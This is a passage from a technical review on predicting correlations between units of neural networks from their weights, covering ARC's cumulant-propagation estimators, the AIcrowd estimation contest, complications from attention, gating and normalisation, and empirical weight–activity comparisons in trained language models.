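For ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the advantage was 10- to 100-fold, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.) With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked fourth cumulants did worse than sampling.

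These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because Wu and colleagues made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware. The scores also cover only average outputs. The algorithm computes covariances along the way when K is at least 2, but the team did not test their accuracy.

Errors accumulate with depth because each layer's cumulants are estimated from the previous layer's approximate ones, and each estimate adds its own error. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers, and their measurements at width 256 roughly matched this. At that rate, going from 4 hidden layers to 32 multiplies the squared error by 64 for K = 2 and by 512 for K = 3, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth.

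ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd set up a public contest to improve the algorithms. Its first prize round, Phase 1, used random ReLU networks of width 256 and depth 32. Entrants had to estimate the average activity of every unit in the last layer, using no more computation than about 65,000 runs of the network would take.

In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, one entrant, Pepper (2026), combined analytic propagation with corrections learned from 499,000 random networks. The method's squared error was about four times that of an efficient form of sampling given the same computation. Carrying the full set of third cumulants would have taken 1.4 to 3.4 times the computation allowed, so Pepper used a substitute that needed less computation but became inaccurate in deep layers.

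Two of Pepper's experiments show that the formulas for a single layer were good enough, and that the difficulty was getting accurate inputs for them after many layers. In one, feeding the true means and covariances into the calculation at every layer reduced its error to about a fifth of the error from sampling. In the other, which used a simpler version that tracked means and covariances, supplying each unit's true third and fourth cumulants cut the final error about 500-fold.

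Other entrants had similar experiences. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes an analytic estimator with full covariances that scored worse than ordinary sampling, and an improved sampler that scored 23 times better. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the entries (jamesrahenry, 2026), reports another team's finding that 95% of the error at a typical layer came from the previous layer. A third team improved substantially on K = 3 by rebuilding fourth cumulants from a few fitted patterns, but the resulting error was still 7.9 times that of the team's best sampling method.

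The survey also compares a basic analytic estimator with plain sampling at five widths and seven depths. At width 256 and depth 32, the two had about equal errors when sampling was limited to 512 runs. Sampling becomes more accurate with more runs, whereas the analytic error stays fixed unless the method tracks more cumulants. This difference helps explain why sampling won at the contest's larger budget. Sampling overtook the analytic method before depth 24 in networks of width 64, but not before about depth 48 in networks of width 1,024.

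According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower (width 1,024, depth 16) to give cumulant methods a better chance.

This reversed the result. In *Everything we tried*, the Phase 2 entrant 504aldo adapted the K = 3 algorithm and added an approximation to the fourth cumulants. The resulting squared error was about 185 times lower than covariance propagation's. On the contest's score, which multiplies error by computation, 504aldo puts the method's advantage over sampling at about 200-fold.

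The entry also shows how much a deep network's activity depends on its early layers. Each ReLU layer creates new third cumulants, and every later layer transforms them. Leaving out even one layer's contribution roughly quadrupled the final error. The next ReLU layer uses only the cumulants that include some unit at least twice, such as κᵢᵢⱼ, but those had to be accurate to about 2%.

These results come from public leaderboards and the entrants' own tests. AIcrowd bases the prizes on separate evaluations, and the Phase 1 evaluation was still in progress when Phase 2 opened. Phase 2 submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and an entrant said the winners would be announced on 15 November.

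### From random to trained networks

All the networks in the contest had random weights, as did those in the original paper. ARC states that its methods rely on random weights. The methods start from a Gaussian approximation and track the lowest-order departures from it, whereas in a trained network particular higher-order departures can matter much more.

One small experiment may illustrate the difficulty. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They calculated the expected difference between the two networks from the weights, rather than measuring it on samples, and adjusted the smaller network to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the smaller network's weights moved away from their random starting values.

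The Gaussian approximation can still hold after training. Moment matching was accurate on Wright and colleagues' trained digit classifier, although that test used only noise around single images.

ARC proposes giving the estimation algorithm "advice" about which higher-order dependencies to track. In the example of units P and Q, the advice could be that units 1, 2 and 3 depend on one another jointly. The algorithm could then track that one cumulant without computing millions of others. ARC imagines updating the advice at every training step, so that it grows with the structure in the weights.

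One version of the idea would describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution than the one used to initialize them. The algorithm could then treat whatever the structure doesn't explain as random. ARC doubts that this would work exactly as stated. ARC compares the results for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step, which covers training, to be much harder.

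The advice would also change the task of predicting activity from weights. Wu and colleagues think that finding the relevant structure will probably require access to the training process. Someone who has only the final weights might therefore lack information needed to calculate the correlations, even though the weights and the input distribution determine them in principle.

### Attention weights that depend on the input

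The steady-state method's fourth assumption is that the connections are fixed and complete. Ordinary layered networks satisfy it because they apply the same weights to every input, but transformers do not, because their attention heads compute new attention weights for each text.

Consider an attention head that reads two earlier tokens. Its output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the values at the two tokens and a₁ and a₂ are the attention weights. If both tokens match the head's query equally well, each weight is 0.5. Raising the first token's match score by 1 changes the weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The effect on the output depends on the text:

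| Text | v₁ | v₂ | Output with equal scores | Output after raising token 1's score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.46 | +0.46 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.46 |

A unit that raises the first token's match score therefore excites the head's output in text X and inhibits it in text Y, although the weights are the same in both. The unit's effective connection to the output averages to zero over the two texts.

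Predicting the correlation between two attention heads' outputs requires knowing how their attention patterns vary together, not just their average attention weights. Suppose that each head reads one of two tokens, picking each token half the time, and that the values at the tokens are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the heads always read the same token, their outputs have a correlation of 1. If they choose independently, the correlation is 0.5, and if they always read different tokens, it is 0. The average attention weights are 0.5 in all three cases. Treating these averages as fixed connections would make both outputs equal to half the sum of the two values, which gives a correlation of 1 in every case.

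### Gates and normalisation

The feedforward part of many transformers uses gated layers. Each gated unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs, a and b, and multiplies them, usually after passing one through an activation function. Without the activation function, the output is ab, so the effective connection from b to the output is a. Raising b therefore raises the output when a is 1 and lowers it when a is −1.

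When a and b are independent and take the values 1 and −1 equally often, the output is uncorrelated with either, even though a and b together determine it completely. This case is the first row of the table for units 1, 2 and 3. A gate can therefore create, in one step, the kind of three-way dependence that covariances don't capture.

Multiplication does not make the calculation impossible. For four jointly Gaussian signals with mean 0, the covariance of two products is

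Cov(ab, cd) = Cov(a, c)Cov(b, d) + Cov(a, d)Cov(b, c)

Suppose all four signals have variance 1, the correlation is −0.5 both between a and c and between b and d, and all other pairs are independent. The two gated outputs then have a correlation of +0.25. The next layer is a problem because a product of Gaussian signals is not Gaussian. If the two signals are independent, their product lies more than three standard deviations from its mean on about 2% of inputs, compared with 0.3% for a Gaussian.

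Normalisation links units that have no weight between them. A common version divides each unit's activity by the vector's root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared activity. For two units with activities 3 and 4, the root mean square is 3.54, so the first unit's activity becomes 0.85. The second unit's effect on the first again changes sign with the input. If the second unit's activity rises from 4 to 5, the first unit's normalised activity falls from 0.85 to 0.73. If the first unit's activity is −3 instead of 3, the same rise increases its normalised activity from −0.85 to −0.73.

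This may matter little in a wide layer. If a vector contains 1,000 independent Gaussian units with mean 0 and variance 1, the divisor varies by only about 2% from one input to the next, so a fixed number approximates it well. The approximation fails if a few units dominate. A unit that is 30 times as active as each of the other 999 contributes nearly half of the sum of squares, so changes in its activity rescale the whole vector.

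Because of attention, gating and normalisation, a transformer has no single weight graph between positions in a text. Calculating derivatives at a fixed text gives a graph of effective connections for small changes around that text. Averaging these graphs over many texts can cancel strong connections, as in texts X and Y. Li and colleagues' structural measure for attention heads avoids this because it describes only potential communication.

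### If activity can be recorded, why calculate it?

For correlations over ordinary inputs, there is no need to predict from the weights, because one can simply run the network and measure them. Recording activity on 10,000 independent inputs estimates a weak correlation with a standard error of about 0.01, whatever the architecture. This measurement requires no Gaussian approximation and includes every effect of attention, gating and normalisation.

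The main reply concerns events too rare to appear in a sample. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. The conditions are independent, and each holds on one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million inputs and multiply them.

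Wu and colleagues tested a simpler version on 205 random networks of width 256. They replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability that a unit's total exceeded 3. The K = 3 algorithm used about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. For an event with a probability of two in a million, a sample of that size contains no such event about 99% of the time, and otherwise gives an estimate about 100 times too high. The algorithm's typical error at that probability was under 30% of the true value. It did better than sampling and three other methods down to probabilities of about two in 100 million.

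This could matter for safety because a model may behave well on every input its developers try and still cause serious harm in rare circumstances. Wu and colleagues suggest training models to reduce a calculated estimate of such harm. The estimate would account for a dangerous event even if it never appeared in the training data.

The evidence does not yet extend that far, because the test used random networks and Gaussian inputs. The team lists real data sets, for which nobody has a formula, as an open problem. Wrong assumptions about structure could also cause very large errors. If ARC's three conditions each had probability 10⁻⁶ and always occurred together, the probability of a catastrophe would be 10⁻⁶. Assuming independence would give 10⁻¹⁸, which is too low by a factor of a trillion.

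ARC wants an algorithm that can use a formal explanation of a network, and does not expect people to find and read this structure themselves. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to understand. Most interpretability research instead looks for descriptions that people can follow.

Rare events are also a weak reason to predict correlations in particular. Suppose two units normally have variance 1 and no correlation, but both jump to 10 on one input in a million. The jump adds only 0.0001 to their covariance. Such an event would be hard to see even in an exact correlation matrix, so finding it requires a method that measures the extremes of the distribution.

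## Comparisons of weights with measured activity in trained networks

The most accurate calculations assume random weights, so only experiments can show how well a trained network's weights predict its correlations. Researchers have mostly compared recorded activity with simple measures of the weights, such as cosines or connection strengths, without calculating how signals spread through the network.

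### Average similarity in small classifiers

Jin, Yi and Huang (2022), in *Neuronal Correlation*, made an early comparison in networks trained on handwritten digits. For each layer, they computed the average size of the correlation between two units' activities and the average cosine between the units' incoming weights, both over all pairs of units. They proposed estimating the first average from the second, because computing the cosines requires only the weight matrix.

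In three networks with ReLU units, the average correlation in the last hidden layer was about 0.22, 0.32 and 0.4, and the average cosine rose in the same order. This is weak evidence, because three networks would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. The networks also had two, three and four hidden layers, so depth may have raised both averages.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that correlations also depend on the covariance of the previous layer's activity, but they treat the cosine as the main influence because the average correlation in that layer usually stays stable during training. Cosines are reliable only when the covariance is close to the identity matrix, and a stable covariance can still be far from it. Their main test, which did not involve cosines, compared the average correlation before and after the activation function in a network with four hidden layers of 30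 units. The two averages were close, especially for tanh units. By their own formula, the average before the activation function already depends on the previous layer's covariance. The test therefore shows that the activation function changed the average little, but not that the weights predict it.

Similar averages are also weak evidence that cosines predict the correlations of individual pairs. Suppose the three pairs in a layer of three units have cosines of 0.9, 0 and 0, and correlations of 0, 0 and 0.9. Both averages are 0.3, but the pair with the highest cosine is not the most correlated pair.

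### Connection strength and activity of attention heads

Li and colleagues made a comparison pair by pair, using the attention heads of three language models. Their structural measure, introduced earlier, adds up how far a later head's queries, keys and values can pick up what an earlier head writes. For an earlier head A and a later head B, let **V**(A) be the product of A's value and output matrices, and **K**(B) the product of B's query and key matrices. The measure is then

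‖**V**(A)**K**(B)‖ + ‖**V**(A)**K**(B)ᵀ‖ + ‖**V**(A)**V**(B)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the size of a matrix, defined as before.

The activity measure is the correlation between the lengths of the attention heads' output vectors. The correlations come from about 50,000 tokens of varied text for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and from 100,000 tokens for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which have 144 heads each.

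Lengths carry no information about direction. If two heads always write opposite vectors, their outputs cancel out, but their lengths are perfectly correlated. In the simplest case, where each head writes a single Gaussian number with mean 0, correlations of 0.5 and −0.5 between the two numbers both give a correlation of 0.22 between their absolute values. An exact covariance calculation would therefore still need a further step to predict the correlation between lengths.

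### Shared input

All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so their activity can be correlated even though no signal passes between them. Li and colleagues consider this the main artefact in their data and report that it inflates correlations within a layer by orders of magnitude. The same effect occurred in the earlier network where one unit drove two others.

To correct for it, they measure the length of the residual stream at each token. They use linear regression to remove the part of each head's signal that this length predicts, then correlate what remains. Brain researchers do something similar with the signal averaged over the whole brain.

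Regressing out one number per token cannot remove everything the heads share. Suppose two heads in a layer both respond to the sum of the same two independent signals, and each also has independent variation of its own, all with variance 1. The heads then have a correlation of 2/3. Regressing out one of the shared signals lowers it to 1/2, although neither head influences the other.

Removing the wrong signal can also create correlations. If two heads vary independently with equal variance, regressing out the sum of their activities leaves remainders with a correlation of −1. Li and colleagues' formula appears to use the residual stream at the start of the network, before any head has written to it. This avoids regressing out the heads' own activity, but it does not remove what earlier heads contribute to the shared input.

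The correction makes sense for someone looking for direct communication between heads. In the steady-state calculation, however, shared input is one of the reasons why unconnected units covary, and the term **WW**ᵀ in the path series predicts it. Anyone who removes a shared signal r from the measured correlations must therefore remove it from the predicted ones too. The corrected prediction for units i and j is

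Cᵢⱼ − CᵢᵣCⱼᵣ/Cᵣᵣ

and the same formula with j = i corrects the variances. For the two heads above, this reduces the covariance from 2 to 1 and each variance from 3 to 2, which gives the correct 1/2.

Llama's attention heads come in groups of four that share key and value matrices, which allows a test of how much shared input matters. The corrected correlations between heads in the same layer had an average size of 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups. Li and colleagues had predicted a difference before collecting the data, and none of 10,000 random shuffles of the group labels produced one as large.

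This is the clearest link between weights and activity in the study. The heads in a group are similar because they read the residual stream with partly identical weights, not because they are connected, since heads in the same layer have no connections to each other. The finding therefore supports comparing incoming weights, as cosine similarity does. But the weight sharing is part of the architecture, so one could have predicted the similarity without looking at the trained weights.

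### Structure–function coupling

Li and colleagues then correlated structural connectivity with the corrected functional connectivity across all pairs of heads in different layers. They repeated this within the early, middle and late thirds of each model.

| Model | All layers | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.075 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 Small | −0.03 | not stated | 0.20 | 0.20 |
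| Pythia-160M | 0.00 | 0.40 | not stated | −0.07 |

Connection strength accounts for about 0.6% of the variation between pairs in Llama and 16% in Pythia's early layers, the highest value. In one of the brain studies described earlier, raw connection strengths scored 0.23 to 0.27 for individual people.

The overall value can be near zero even when the values within thirds are clearly positive. If both heads must lie in the same third, the thirds of a 12-layer model include only 18 of its 66 pairs of layers, so most connections count only towards the overall value. Pooling can also reverse the sign of the coupling. Suppose three early pairs of heads have strengths 1, 2 and 3 and correlations 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, while three late pairs have strengths 4, 5 and 6 and correlations 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The coupling is 1 within each group and −0.63 overall.

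GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M have the same numbers of layers and heads and processed the same text, yet their coupling is strongest at different depths. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to training. The two models differ in their training data, tokenizer, optimiser and method of encoding token positions, and the study did not separate the effects of these factors. It also included only one network of each kind, so a similar difference could exist between two training runs with identical settings.

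It is hard to judge whether a coupling of 0.075 is more than chance, because Llama's more than 500,000 pairs of heads in different layers are not independent. The pairs share only 1,024 heads, and both strength and correlation may vary with depth. If the pairs were independent, the value would be highly significant. A suitable null model would shuffle the heads within each layer, which keeps the average strength between any two layers but destroys the link between a head's weights and its activity. Li and colleagues include this shuffle among their methods but report no null value for the coupling. They also use a version of GPT-2 Small with random weights to check how the heads form groups, but do not report its coupling.

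The study did not use the steady-state calculation, so its low values do not show that the calculation would fail on these models. Connection strength covers only the direct link between two heads, while the calculation would also include indirect paths, shared drivers and the input covariance. Indirect paths alone can produce a substantial correlation, as they did between the ends of the three-unit line.

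One also cannot put these connection strengths directly into the Lyapunov equation, because they have no signs and multiplying them along a path can give the wrong answer. For example, head A may write in a direction that head B reads, and B may write in a direction that head C reads, but B may still pass none of A's signal on to C. The product of the two strengths is then positive even though the product of the underlying matrices is zero. A path calculation would have to keep the full matrices, and would still need a way to handle attention weights that change with the text.

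### Strong weights between features that are never active together

Some researchers study features instead of heads. They train a transcoder, a wide layer whose units are rarely active, to approximate a model's feedforward layer. Each unit, called a feature, tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer language model in *Circuit Tracing*. They defined a "virtual weight" between two features as the dot product of what the earlier one writes to the residual stream and what the later one reads from it. Some large virtual weights joined features that were never active together on real text, which the team calls interference. For a feature that promoted the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games.

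Interference is likely whenever a model has many more features than dimensions. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, but among 10 million random directions, the one closest to a given feature would have a cosine of about 0.17 with it. A search for the largest weights will therefore find many that reflect only chance overlap.

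Ameisen and colleagues corrected the virtual weight from feature i to feature j by multiplying it by

E[aᵢaⱼ]/E[aⱼ]

where a is a feature's activity and E an average over text. This removed many of the unrelated connections. It also moved some extremely small virtual weights near the top of the list, which the team takes as a sign that the result relies heavily on the measured joint activity. For predicting joint activity, the correction would be circular.

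Restricting the set of features also helped. When the team kept only the 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition, most of the connections between them made sense. This restriction uses less information about activity, since it requires knowing only which features a task involves, not which pairs are active together.

The same study contains a successful use of the path series from the brain models. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues built a graph of the direct effects between active features, with attention patterns held fixed. They took absolute values, scaled the inputs to each feature to sum to 1, and called the resulting matrix **A**. They then added up all paths:

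**A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = (**I** − **A**)⁻¹ − **I**

To check the result, they switched off one feature at a time and measured the change in later ones. The path sums had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) finds that multi-step paths can reconstruct a network's input–output map when it is not apparent from the raw weights. Both results concern how signals travel, so they support the path calculation as a description of effective connectivity. Predicting correlations would also require knowing how the inputs vary.

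In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin (2026) studied joint activity on a larger scale, recording 16,384 features per layer in two Gemma 3 models over a million tokens and linking features that were active together. They report that both models reproduce four properties of cortical networks, including "structural-functional dissociation". The term suggests that wiring and joint activity diverge, which would fit the weak coupling between attention heads. But the abstract neither defines the term nor quantifies it, so this result adds little to the evidence on how well weights predict correlations.

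### Groups of units

Weights might identify groups of units that are active together even if they predict individual correlations poorly. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) measures how strongly a recurrent network divides into groups, once from its weights and once from its activity correlations. *Growing Brains* (2023) is also about how the two kinds of grouping emerge together in recurrent networks. Even if the weights and the correlations divide a network equally strongly, the groups may differ. For example, the weights might divide four units into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while the correlations divide them into {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

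Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compared two ways of grouping components in 20 small networks whose weight matrices had already been broken down into simple components. The first used labels derived from the weights, which showed which components belonged to the same mechanism. The second grouped components by how often the network needed them on the same inputs. The match between the two, scored with the adjusted Rand index (1 for identical groups, about 0 for chance), averaged 0.99, compared with roughly zero after shuffling. On a second set of 27 artificial examples with known groups, the same method did no better than chance.

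The first result shows that weights and joint use can agree almost perfectly in simple networks. However, Mayner measured how much the network depended on each component, not how active it was. The test also ran from activity to weights, so it does not show that joint use can be predicted from the weights alone.

In larger models, similar weights can predict joint activity when the match is very close. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for transcoder features whose incoming and outgoing weights both resembled those of a single feedforward unit, with cosine similarities above about 0.6 or 0.7, and used the unit's activity to predict when the feature was active. The typical score was at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

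The feature and the unit read the same residual stream, so nearly parallel weights should give nearly the same weighted sum. The transcoder was also trained to imitate the layer that contains the unit. Features fired only about a third as often as their matching units, so similar weights did not mean identical activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected strongly matched pairs, so their comparison does not show whether smaller differences in cosine predict smaller differences in correlation.

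Groups based on activity can be meaningful without any comparison with weights. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li and colleagues grouped GPT-2 Small's attention heads by their correlations and compared the groups with seven roles that other researchers had established by intervening on heads. The match was 0.37 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The random-weight network scored 0.05, and shuffling the role labels in the trained network gave a stricter baseline of about 0.17.

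Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, linked features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 if their activity correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. When they suppressed the group of linked features for one country and amplified the group for another, the model answered about the second country 96% of the time. These interventions are the evidence that the groups matter, since a correlation above 0.9 can be easy to reach: two features that are active only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1.

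### The steady-state calculation on trained weights

A search found no study that solves the Lyapunov equation with a trained network's weights and compares the result with measured correlations. The nearest is *Using noise to probe recurrent neural network structure and prune synapses* (2020), which solves this equation for a recurrent network with equal noise in every unit. It uses the covariance to set the probability of keeping each connection when pruning the network, not to predict activity on a task.

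The paper also extends the closed formula for symmetric weights to every normal matrix, meaning one that satisfies **AA**ᵀ = **A**ᵀ**A**. Its derivation amounts to

**C** = −s²(**A** + **A**ᵀ)⁻¹

Any part of the connections that is equal and opposite in the two directions cancels in the sum, as it did for the pair in which one unit excited the other and was inhibited by it. Networks with one-way connections generally don't have normal weight matrices, so a layered network requires the full equation.

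In *Artificial Structure Function Search*, Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026) also borrow from brain research to prune networks. They choose which units to remove by combining the weights with patterns in the output layer's activity, and they judge the method by the pruned network's accuracy.

Two studies from earlier sections come close to a direct test, but Wright and colleagues tested their trained classifier only with noise around single images, and Hawes and Nolan compared main directions rather than correlations between units. A direct test on hidden units and real data would be easy to run.

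### What a fair test would require

*A Path Already Walked* lists the decisions researchers should declare before they test a network graph: how they turn signed effects into connections, whether they ignore direction, what threshold they apply, which null model they use, and what quantity they want to predict on held-out data. The paper reports no experiments of its own, but warns that each choice can change the answer and recommends a narrow first study with one kind of unit and a fixed set of inputs.

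A good first case for the steady-state method would be a layered ReLU network trained on images, with its hidden units as the nodes. The calculation is well defined for such a network, and there is no attention to complicate it. The connections would be the signed, directed weights, with no threshold applied. The method would be used to predict the ordinary correlation between each pair of units' activities over a set of test images.

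The global coupling should stay at 1, since fitting it to the measured correlations would bring back the main weakness of the brain tests. Any other choice, such as how many terms of a series to keep, should be made on one set of units, and the final score should use pairs of units from a separate set. Holding out random pairs is not enough, because pairs that share a unit constrain each other. If unit 2 has a correlation of 0.9 with both unit 1 and unit 3, then units 1 and 3 must have a correlation of at least 0.62.

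The test should compare several predictions for the same pairs:

| Prediction | Information it uses | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer average | The average correlation for the pair's layers, from the other set of units | Shows how much position alone predicts |
| Weight cosine | Incoming weights, for pairs in the same layer | Is the simplest prediction from weights |
| Original brain method | Weights, with equal noise in every unit | Tests direct transfer of the Lyapunov equation |
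| Layer-by-layer calculation, white inputs | Weights and biases, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance | Shows what the weights predict without the data |
| Layer-by-layer calculation, measured inputs | Weights and biases, with the mean and covariance of the data | Tests the adapted method |
| Layer-by-layer calculation, shuffled weights | Each unit's incoming weights in random order, with measured inputs | Shows whether the learned arrangement matters |

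The cosine and the calculation with white inputs give the same prediction in the first layer, before the activation function, and differ only in later layers. With ReLU units and biases, the variance of the white inputs also affects the result, because it determines how often each unit is active. The experimenter should therefore fix this variance in advance, for example at the average variance of the real inputs.

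Running the comparison on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, would also show whether the calculation works for that architecture and data at all. If the calculation works on the untrained copy but fails on the trained network, the dependencies that training creates are a likely cause. If it fails on both, the Gaussian approximation may be unsuitable for the data even before training.

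The score also needs care. Take units A and B from the four-sample example, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), and suppose two further units each copy one input. The cosines and correlations for the six pairs are:

| Pair | Weight cosine | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.60 |
| A and the copy of input 1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| A and the copy of input 2 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| B and the copy of input 1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
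| B and the copy of input 2 | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| The two copies | 0 | 0 |

Across these pairs, the cosines give r = 0.87, which would seem excellent compared with the brain results. But they predict zero correlation between A and B, and the root-mean-square error is 0.31. A study should therefore report the error and the number of wrong signs along with r. It should also report each pair of layers separately, so that differences between layers cannot create or hide a match.

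Measurement noise limits how high any score can be. To estimate the limit, one can split the test inputs into two halves, measure all the correlations in each half, and correlate the two sets of results across pairs. This gives the split-half reliability, ρ. As with repeated brain scans, even a perfect prediction can score only about √ρ against correlations measured on one half, or about √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)) against correlations measured on both halves together. For ρ = 0.8, these limits are 0.89 and 0.94.

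Using more inputs raises the highest score a method can be expected to reach, but the number needed depends on how much the true correlations vary across pairs. With 10,000 independent inputs in each half, weak correlations have a standard error of about 0.01. If the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.1, the reliability is 0.99. If their standard deviation is only 0.01, the reliability is 0.5, and no method could be expected to score above 0.71 against the correlations measured in one half.

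For language models, the halves should contain different documents, because tokens from the same document are not independent. The 50,000 tokens that Li and colleagues used for Llama came from only 24 sequences. Splitting by document is not always possible, as Mayner found with a standard collection of training text that had lost its document labels.

A harder test would use new inputs. The researcher would measure the input covariance for a second data set, predict the new correlations, and only then run the network on that data. The correlations measured on the first data set would be an additional baseline. If the calculation is no more accurate than this baseline, it has no practical advantage over recording activity once. For units A and B, swapping the input variances reverses the sign of the correlation, which the layer rule would predict and the old measurement would miss.
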